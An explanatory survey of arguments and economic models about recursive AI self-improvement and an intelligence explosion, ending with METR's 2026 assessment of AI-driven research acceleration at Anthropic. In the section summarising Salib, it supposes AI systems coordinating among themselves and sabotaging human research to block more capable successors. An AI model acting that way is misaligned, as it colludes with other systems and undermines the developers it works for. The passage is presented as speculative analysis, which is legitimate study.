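Thorstad also objects that performance rises more slowly than computing capacity, as it did in chess. Transistor counts rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This objection weakens premise 3 if the series relies on better hardware, and it weakens any defense of premise 2 that relies on adding hardware. It is weaker against a series that relies on better designs, and it depends on the choice of scale, as the chess record does. Thorstad invites defenders of an explosion to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. They could now name METR's time horizon, though its value as a measure of capability is disputed.

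Thorstad also objects to the conclusion as a whole, arguing that long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so predicting one requires unusually strong evidence. World population grew at an accelerating pace for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity by 2026, but its growth slowed instead. This is a fair warning against extending a curve, but how much evidence we should demand depends on how much growth someone predicts. If AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, as Chalmers suggests for illustration, and "soon after" means 30 years, growth of about 17% a year would be enough. Others predict far more abrupt growth, which would require stronger evidence.

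Nick Bostrom is one of them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he describes the speed of self-improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. As a system becomes more intelligent, it can contribute more of the effort itself, so optimization power grows. Whether improvement speeds up then depends on how recalcitrance changes. The table assumes that optimization power equals the system's intelligence, and that at its starting pace the system would double its intelligence in ten years.

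| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Intelligence after 9 years (start = 1) | After 9.9 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | 10 | 100 |
| Stays the same | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Rises in proportion | 1.9 | 2.0 |

In the first row, intelligence would become infinite in year ten. The second row shows exponential growth, and the third shows linear growth.

Bostrom gets the explosive growth in the first row by supposing that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under constant human effort, roughly in line with past progress in chips and software. This would imply that recalcitrance falls as capacity rises. Thorstad replies that intelligence did not double whenever the number of transistors did, and that the effort was far from constant. He argues that the same record, once corrected for both errors, suggests that recalcitrance rises.

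Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance don't provide the missing support. He suggests that an AI system could improve quickly by reading a vast store of knowledge such as the Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that we may be one clever software insight away from superintelligence. That is possible, but he offers no evidence for it.

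Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, made the criticism mathematical. He divides optimization power into the system's own contribution, which grows with its intelligence *I*, and a fixed contribution from outside, for instance from human researchers. If recalcitrance also grows with intelligence, the formula becomes:

d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / (*cI* + *d*)

Here *aI* is the system's contribution, *b* is the outside help, and *c* and *d* describe the recalcitrance. As *I* becomes large, *b* and *d* stop mattering and the rate settles at *a/c*. Intelligence then grows by the same amount every year, however intelligent the system becomes.

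Benthall shows that Bostrom's ratio doesn't predict an explosion until someone specifies the recalcitrance. But a rise in recalcitrance proportional to intelligence is just as much an assumption as the fall Bostrom assumes. If recalcitrance rises only as fast as the square root of intelligence, growth still speeds up, though less than exponentially. The formula helps clarify disagreements, but it can't settle them, because nobody has measured either half of the ratio and Bostrom supplies no units for doing so.

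In 2013, Yudkowsky reached a similar view of what was missing. He called the central question "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability a mind gains by using more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms to improve itself. He wanted each side to write down its curve for these returns, so people could check which curves history had already ruled out. His evidence from the evolution of the brain counts against curves that flatten sharply before the human level, while Thorstad's counts against curves that stay steep however far research goes. Many curves fit both sets of evidence, including some that lead to an intelligence explosion and some in which improvement fizzles out.

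### Means and surroundings

A system may be able to design a better successor and still lack what it needs to build one. Better chips, for instance, require mines, factories and power stations. Thorstad's third objection is that the slowest part of a process limits how fast the whole can run. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole runs only ten times faster. His fourth objection is that physics sets limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them for long.

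Both objections apply to premise 3. Bottlenecks would mainly slow the series, and physical limits would mainly reduce the number of steps, but neither objection shows that the series ends soon. A tenfold acceleration would turn ten years of progress into one. Chalmers accepts that physics limits intelligence but sees little reason to think that humans are near the limit. It would be odd if evolution had stopped just short of it.

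"Absent defeaters" also protects Chalmers's argument but makes it less useful for forecasting. He counts a shortage of resources as a defeater, although he says the line is blurry between circumstances that stop a system from using an ability and circumstances that mean it never had the ability. If a lack of chips counts as a defeater, a chip shortage can't refute premise 3, but anyone who wants a forecast has to estimate the shortages separately.

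Benthall argues that a mind working alone can improve itself only so far. He takes prediction as an essential part of intelligence and lists four ways a system could get better at it. It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, but only up to the speed of its hardware. It can change its starting assumptions, but without new evidence it has no grounds for choosing better ones. It can collect better data, but only by interacting with the world. These limits mean that self-improvement through thought alone must eventually stop. They don't show how close today's systems are to stopping, and AI companies buy new chips and data all the time.

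François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, went further in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes him describing the brain as one piece of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. Chollet thinks that our environment, not our brain, currently limits our intelligence, and that most human intelligence is in our civilization. If so, improving one brain would achieve little unless everything around it improved too. According to Mind Matters (2018), he still expects intelligence to increase as civilization and AI advance, but at a linear pace.

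Chollet supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He infers from it that general intelligence doesn't exist. He also argues that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, because it comes prepared for hands and a human face. Finally, he cites children who grow up in the wild without human company and never acquire language or other human abilities.

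Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the theorem counts every possible world equally, including worlds in which the past is no guide to the future, whereas our world has patterns. He illustrates this with ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. Another, Laplace's rule, starts at 50% and updates after each throw, giving heads a probability of (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After a couple of hundred throws it does about as well as the first method on the 73% coin, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A human is more general still and would notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule misses. None of the three does better than chance on a fair coin, but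 that hardly matters if the world also contains coins that are biased or follow a pattern.

The theorem fails as an objection because one mind can be far more general than another in the world we live in without being good at every conceivable problem. The octopus example is almost as weak, since people have learned to fly airplanes, which evolution never prepared them for. As for the children, Yudkowsky argues that human brains have always grown up among other humans, so there was no evolutionary pressure for them to work without company. A designer might still build a mind that does, just as engineers build with steel although no animal has steel bones.

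Yudkowsky's best example is the game of Go. Human players learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger opponents, which is the kind of stored culture Chollet means. AlphaGo also started from human games. Less than two years later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with none, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human, so accumulated culture was clearly not essential there. But Go has a few fixed rules and a clear winner, so a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, whereas medicine has no such simulator. Yudkowsky answers that humanity also taught itself everything it knows, without outside help. That is true, but humanity needed thousands of years and had a whole planet to experiment on.

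All that is left of Chollet's case is the claim that improving the mind alone won't remove the delay where learning requires slow experiments or other people's cooperation. That is a claim about speed, and it isn't enough to justify "impossibility". Yudkowsky says his reply only tests Chollet's arguments and doesn't try to make the whole case for an explosion. Refuting those arguments adds no support for the proportionality thesis.

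### Whether a system would build its successor

Forecasts of an explosion usually assume that a capable system will improve itself if it can, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, turns this around. People worry about building machines more capable than themselves, because they don't know how to guarantee that those machines will share their goals. A machine that was about to build a more capable machine would have the same problem. (Salib writes of what AI systems "want" and "fear", but he means only that they would act as if they did.)

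His example is a system, AI1, that makes paper clips. If AI1 gives its successor, AI2, the same goal but each gets credit only for its own paper clips, AI1 has built a stronger competitor for steel. Even if both work toward one shared score, their goals may diverge, because training can instill a goal that was only correlated with the score. AI1 may have learned to value bending metal, while AI2 may discover that casting clips is faster and learn to value that. AI2 would make more clips, but it would be a disaster by AI1's standards.

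Researchers have observed this kind of error. One team rewarded an AI system for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce, so collecting every key made sense. When the team put the system in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Salib argues that a system with such a mistaken goal couldn't easily copy it into a successor, because no one, including the system, can find that goal among billions of numerical settings.

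Salib considers several ways AI1 could avoid this problem. It could make exact copies of itself, but a million systems that each value their own metal-bending would be rivals. It could move to faster hardware, which is safer for its goals, but building a chip factory would attract attention. Or it could first work out how to give a successor the right goals. Salib expects AI systems to recognize the danger first, become able to improve themselves second, and find a way to secure a successor's goals last, because that is the hardest of the three. If so, AI systems of roughly human level would stop improving themselves, at least until they had solved the last problem.

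But a cautious system might still build a successor. Suppose the successor would achieve ten times as much as the present system if it shared the system's goal, and nothing of value if it didn't. A system that cared only about the average result would build the successor if it thought the chance of a shared goal was better than one in ten. It might accept even worse odds if people were going to replace it anyway, since a successor it had helped to design might keep some of its goals. And if its goal concerned the world, such as ending a disease, instead of its own performance, an improved copy would help achieve it. Salib thinks that goals about a system's own performance are more likely, because training rewards a system for what it does itself.

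Competition is another problem for his conclusion. Many people who fear advanced AI build it anyway because they expect rivals to do so. Salib answers that AI systems might coordinate better than humans, because they could show each other their code or because there would be few of them. They might even sabotage human research to prevent more capable systems from appearing, which would slow self-improvement but would be worrying in itself.

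His argument also covers only systems that pursue their own goals and understand what a successor might do to those goals. He acknowledges that people could use narrower AI tools, with no such awareness, to build better AI, and calls this a serious danger. Claude's work on its own successors suggests that a system can do much of the work of building better AI under human direction without refusing, but doesn't show what it would do if the decision were its own. Chalmers considers whether a single AI+ that greatly values creating more capable systems would be enough to produce them. He thinks this may be right if that system comes first, but that otherwise other AI+ systems might keep it in check.

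### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026, Dean Ball drew a distinction in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that also depends on whether the machine or people decide. Ball works at OpenAI and says the views are his own. He calls it weak recursion when a technology is a key input for making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railroads carried the rails for new railroads. Strong recursion occurs when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own. As far as we know, this has never happened. Ball points out that not even humans do it, because parents don't design better brains for their children.

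Ball sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion at the AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Ball suspects that people very often specified those tasks. He concludes that humans must keep control of AI development, but that the risks of weak recursion don't justify a ban on using AI to build better AI. Such a ban would hurt his employer, so readers may want to check his reasoning especially carefully.

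The distinction is useful, but it concerns who is in charge rather than how fast progress is. Progress could accelerate for years with people still choosing every goal and AI doing nearly all the work, while a system that designed its successor entirely alone might stall after two rounds. Ball expects that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than anyone has seen.

Good and Chalmers argue for strong recursion, since in their series each machine creates the next. Bostrom's ratio and Yudkowsky's returns on reinvestment fit both kinds, because the effort can come from the system or from people. Chollet's picture of a civilization gradually improving its own tools supports weak recursion and counts against strong recursion. Benthall's limits apply to a machine working alone and loosen once people bring it chips and data. Thorstad's objections apply to long-lasting acceleration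 of either kind, but they are compatible with weak recursion that brings large gains and then slows down. Salib gives a reason to doubt only strong recursion, because in weak recursion people decide whether to build the next system.

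## When the self-improvement loop accelerates and when it fades

Economists already had an equation for the kind of curve that Yudkowsky asked for, because they had long studied a similar loop in which research produces knowledge, and that knowledge makes further research easier or harder. Most recent models of AI progress start from a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

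Here *A* is the quality of the software, *R* is research effort, and δ is a constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures *A* by the computing power needed to train a system to a given level, so *A* doubles when that requirement halves. If the exponent λ is 1, twice as many researchers get twice as much done in a year. If λ is smaller, they get less than twice as much done because they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces.

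Ideas do seem to get harder to find, as Thorstad argues. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that found this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Tadepalli gives examples from AI, where researchers gained a good deal by removing duplicated text from training data and by correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data, but can't make either gain again. As long as people do all the research, growth therefore slows unless companies keep hiring researchers.

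Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so *R* doubles whenever *A* does. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the returns parameter *r* = λ/β is above 1. The same number tells us how many times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. This is useful because people can estimate it from the history of human research, before any such loop exists. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it passes 1 at the same point.)

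The table works through three cases with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

| *r* | Growth in workforce per doubling of software | Extra effort needed to keep the same pace | Length of successive doublings, in months | Software quality after three years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2× | 1.4× | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … | 68 |
| 1 | 2× | 2× | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 8 |
| 0.5 | 2× | 4× | 12, 24, 48, 96 … | 4 |

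With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months in total. By month 40 the software is almost 1,800 times better than at the start, and at month 41 the equation gives infinity. No real process can do that, so the model must fail before then. With *r* = 0.5, software quality rises by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling but never reaches zero.

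A fading loop can still matter a great deal if automation sharply speeds up progress at the start. Suppose *r* is 0.5, but artificial researchers at first make progress ten times faster, so that a doubling takes 1.2 months instead of 12. The speed then halves with every doubling. It returns to normal after about 11 months, but by then the software is ten times better, an improvement that would have taken more than three years at the old pace. People living through such a burst might not be able to tell it from an intelligence explosion, though it wouldn't meet any strict definition of one.

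### Estimates of the returns parameter

Tadepalli collected published estimates of *r* from several fields and added one of his own, mainly about the cost of running AI models. The last column is a conversion with λ = 1.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 115% |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 96% |
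| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 89% |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 87% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 72% |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization, give a range of 1 to 4 but no central estimate. Most of the central estimates in the table are above 1, but four of the five ranges include values below 1. The evidence is therefore compatible with both an explosion and a fade.

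How far *r* is above 1 matters more than whether it is above 1. At Tadepalli's central value of 1.07, software would be about nine times better after three years, compared with eight times at exactly 1, and the equation would take more than 22 years to reach infinity. Hardware, companies and governments would change in that time, so a model that holds everything else fixed would be of little use.

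All the estimates also come from periods when humans did nearly all the research and had more chips every year. Applying them to a future loop assumes that artificial researchers would add to progress as people did, and that they could do so without the extra chips.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in the loop described above the number of artificial researchers grows while the number of chips doesn't. How much this slows research depends on how easily thinking can replace computing, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, like flour and ovens in a bakery, and a shortage of one limits output however much there is of the other.

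If the elasticity is 0.5 and both inputs have equal weight, the formula is simple:

research output = 1 / (0.5/thinking + 0.5/computing)

With an elasticity of 0.5 and one unit each of thinking and computing, output is 1. Ten times as much thinking raises it to 1.8, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Unlimited thinking only doubles it, because the experiments still take as long as before. The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.8, unlimited thinking multiplies output by 16, and at 0.9 by 512. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. If thinking and computing are complements, then, a software-only loop must eventually reach a limit, but that could happen almost at once or only after research has become hundreds of times faster.

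In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive what this means for the long run. If the elasticity is above 1, the earlier condition holds and *r* only has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, *r* has to exceed 2. If it is below 1, growth explodes only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

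They then tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies buy. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. When researchers' pay rises relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing will buy much more computing per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix.

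Measured this way, the elasticity is 2.58. A 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing per employee, so computing and employees look like strong substitutes. But this treats every unit of computing as equally useful for research, whereas an experiment with a model the size of GPT-4 takes far more computing than one with GPT-2. Whitfill and Wu therefore also ran a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the newest models, and got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

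The two results differ because computing became cheaper while experiments near the size of the newest models became more expensive. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing and a shrinking share on staff. If we count raw computing, they bought more as its price fell fast, which suggests that it could replace staff. If we count the large experiments instead, companies spent a larger share on them even though growing models pushed their price up faster than wages, which suggests that companies had no alternative.

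The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. They took the ratio from a single press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate by Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second result in particular could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant.

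Those who expect a software-only explosion suggest several ways around the bottleneck. Better researchers can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each one. They can also run small experiments and use them to predict results at full size. If results from a model a thousandth of the size carry over reliably, the computing power for one full-sized run is enough for a thousand experiments. Human researchers already do this, so it removes the bottleneck only if AI keeps getting better at it. More efficient software doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because it makes the newest model more powerful along with the experiments, which raises the standard the experiments have to match. Eth and Davidson at Forethought consider a different workaround, in which AI systems keep speeding up the training of their successors.

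Some past improvements may also have depended on growing hardware. Tadepalli reports an experiment in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for an efficiency gain of nearly 7,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on model size contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. If this pattern continued with a fixed number of chips, new methods would soon stop bringing gains. Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that work better in larger models because they expected more chips every year. With fixed hardware, researchers or the AI systems working with them would have had reason to look for other methods.

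### The time each round takes

If *r* is 2 and computing power is no obstacle, the ninth doubling in the table above would take about three weeks, the twelfth eight days and the twentieth half a day. The equation allows such short doubling times because it treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain in the software immediately contributed to the next. In practice, people or AI systems have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with research. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity by a fixed date.

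He reasons that if no round can take less than, say, a week, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, however large the gains are. Growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit into the time before it, which requires the length of a round to approach zero.

The time per round also has to fall fast enough. Suppose the *n*th round takes 12/*n* months, so the first five take 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. The rounds become arbitrarily short, but their total length still grows without limit. Only finitely many are complete by any given date, so even an enormous gain per round doesn't produce a vertical line. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, as in 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and a small fixed gain per round is enough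 to produce a vertical line.

| | Gains add up without limit | Gains add up to a finite total |
|---|---|---|
| **All rounds fit into a finite time** | Vertical line | Levels off |
| **Rounds need unlimited time** | No vertical line, but growth can be faster than exponential | Levels off |

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop of the halving kind in 1985. If artificial researchers took over the work of making computers faster, each doubling in computer speed would also double the speed of the researchers. Successive doublings would take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and computer speed would reach infinity after four years. Solomonoff's example has the right mathematical form, but new generations of chips come from factories, and designers who think twice as fast don't get those factories built in half the time.

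Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites the instructions and tools around a model. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. He makes a similar point about the workaround that Eth and Davidson describe. Training can become faster for a while, but he expects training time to reach some minimum.

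Ruling out infinity is useful, even though nobody expected a real system to get there, because it suggests where the acceleration would end. Ord describes a path that he finds plausible if each round improves the system by a fixed percentage. At first people do the research, and growth is exponential. As AI takes over, rounds become shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate. It levels off as the systems approach some limit, which could be the best that a given kind of chip or algorithm allows, far below any limit on intelligence itself.

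The faster exponential could be very fast. If each generation doubled the quality of the software and the generation time fell from a year to a month, software would improve more than 4,000-fold per year without further acceleration. Ord therefore recommends measuring generation times and suggests governments could require AI companies to report them. He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from a few good months. If a measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential, but the curve would never become vertical if that pattern continued.

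### More researchers or better ones

In the models so far, better software mainly means more artificial researchers on the same chips. Ord points out that this describes a labor explosion more than an intelligence explosion. He sees it as something like a lower bound, since an AI system could also work on making its successors more intelligent. Tadepalli, by contrast, argues that more researchers alone may not be enough. The standard equation implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

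His own model divides AI research into many tasks that can't easily replace one another, and it separates two kinds of progress. Coverage is the share of the tasks that AI can do at all (Tadepalli calls this "capability"). Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it covers. If a system that can already write code starts writing better code with the same computing power, that counts as efficiency.

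If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still require humans limit research output. Tadepalli assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks. At that value, if AI covers half the tasks, even unlimited artificial labor raises research output no more than about sixfold. If it covers nine-tenths, the maximum is about 370-fold. If only coverage improves, the same artificial workforce is spread over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, because rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

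For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a returns parameter like *r*, which has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate. For efficiency, it is 1.07. He gets this by comparing the logarithms of two growth factors. AI models became about 2.5 times more efficient per year, while research staff grew by a factor of about 2.4. The 2.5 figure combines four estimates that disagree widely, with one implying an improvement of about 9% a year and another more than a threefold improvement.

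The estimate for coverage is 3.45, which looks comfortable but relies on more assumptions. Nobody has published a list of everything AI researchers do that records which tasks AI can take over, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software. He assumes that AI can do all research tasks up to a certain length and none beyond it, and uses the lengths of 96 test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. Coverage grows more slowly than he estimates if real research contains more long projects than METR's tests do, or if choosing a research direction is hard for reasons unrelated to length.

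In his simulations, efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of cases. An explosion occurs in 49% of cases, but he notes that this share is not a probability, because he chose the ranges of his inputs to span the published evidence. Better data on efficiency alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than better data on all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the share would presumably be lower if that bottleneck is severe. The share could be higher, however, because the model does not separately account for AI that is better than any human at choosing what to work on, and because AI never takes over the last of the human tasks in it.

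### How strong the loop was in 2026

Tadepalli asks whether the loop could explode if progress continued at its recent rates. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong it already is. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress speeds up with no growth in staff or chips. Their measure of the loop's strength multiplies three numbers:

strength = (return to research) × (extra research effort per point of AI ability) × (points of ability gained from better software)

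If the result is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. The calculation measures ability in points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It uses 1 for the return to research, because software efficiency and research inputs each roughly tripled every year. Doubling the computing power used to train a model adds about 4.5 points, an estimate based on Epoch's data, and the calculation assumes that doubling software efficiency does the same.

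The remaining number is the hardest to measure, so they calculate what it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each doubling of software quality has to at least double research effort. Since each doubling adds 4.5 points, each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to it made the company's research 15% more productive.

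To estimate how much each point added to productivity, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The required 15% per point would have meant a roughly tenfold gain.

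The formula's result depends on which inputs one chooses. The next table shows this by applying the formula to other figures that Cunningham and colleagues list among the existing evidence.

| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Improvement in software efficiency per year | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 4× (Anthropic's engineers) | 3× | 0.56 |
| 2× (METR survey of technical workers, high end) | 3× | 0.28 |
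| 1.4× (the same survey, low end) | 3× | 0.14 |
| 4× (Anthropic's engineers) | 10× | 1.2 |

The tenfold rate in the last row comes from a 2026 estimate that covers the whole process of building a model, not only the initial training. That rate would put the loop above the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate, and research requires more than engineers' time. Research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower the return to research and weaken the loop.

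Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is more skeptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He writes that the loop "would need to be roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself", and he bases a chart of its strength on Cunningham and colleagues' model. His range corresponds to a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, close to what the low end of METR's survey implies. With the other inputs unchanged, research productivity would have risen by only about 30 to 65% over the 16 points. Naam still expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, and he acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

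In both Naam's range and Cunningham and colleagues' central calculation, the loop was too weak to sustain itself, but a gap of less than a factor of two is very different from a factor of ten. If productivity rises by several percent with each point on the index, and the index rises by about 15 points a year, the smaller gap could close soon. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when the models were hardly useful to them. In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill called the calculation "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

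The loop could also weaken after strengthening. AI may greatly improve some parts of building a model and hardly affect others, which then hold back the whole process in the way Thorstad describes. Some steps also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then slows until AI starts to help with the parts that hold it back.

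All these estimates appeared between July and October 2026, before METR found in November that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. That doubling would not by itself mean the loop is above the threshold. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop with a constant strength *s* below 1 eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − *s*), relative to the same growth in research inputs without feedback, so a strength of 0.5 is enough to double it. The pace stays at that level as long as those inputs keep growing, and falls back if they stop.

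AI companies keep buying more chips, partly because better AI brings in revenue and investment. That money also funds more training, data and experiments, which improve AI again. When Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops, their strength adds to that of the software loop, and only the total has to reach the threshold. Progress could therefore accelerate even with a software loop of 0.56, if the economic loops made up the difference. The researchers expect the economic loops to be slower than the software loop and have not yet estimated their strength.

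## Evidence from AI systems that work on AI

Measuring the self-improvement loop requires data from inside AI companies, and most public information comes from the companies themselves. The main outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and what might stop it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, and interviewed about 15 people. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in training methods, and figures on computing power and the company's spending on AI agents. Anthropic denied a few of their requests for data.

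### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index has risen at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

METR's overall judgment is more cautious. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can check. METR is less sure how far the speed-up extends to broader, vaguer work.

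Much of the evidence comes from three unreleased models that outperform any public model. The Indian Express reports that METR knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise no change in pace. That interpretation is much harder to defend when the internal models are included. These models are also why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model.

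The result surprised METR's team. AI progress depends heavily on growing computing power, and research usually has diminishing returns, so they had thought a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in some other input. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### The cause of the speed-up

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more computing power every year, but steady growth in computing power explains steady progress, not a change in pace. Suppose a company triples its training compute every year and this alone adds 10 points a year to its index. To gain 19 points a year in the same way, the company would have to increase its training compute about eightfold every year.

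This answers only part of the objection that spending on computing also grew. Companies also need chips to run experiments and AI agents, so some of the speed-up that METR credits to AI may depend on Anthropic buying more and more computing power for its agents. If so, AI would still be producing the speed-up, but the speed-up could weaken when the spending stops growing.

According to Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also concluded that a burst of hiring, a large new store of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. A single breakthrough should lift the index once, after which it would rise at the old rate, but Anthropic's index has kept rising at the faster rate for about a year.

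METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, although it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the contributions add up, Anthropic's pace would have risen from 1 to about 1.2 without AI's help, and AI added the other 0.7. METR reached its estimate by elimination, so the estimate depends on METR having thought of all the alternatives. For example, several smaller breakthroughs in a row could also produce a lasting rise. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how well METR ruled out such possibilities.

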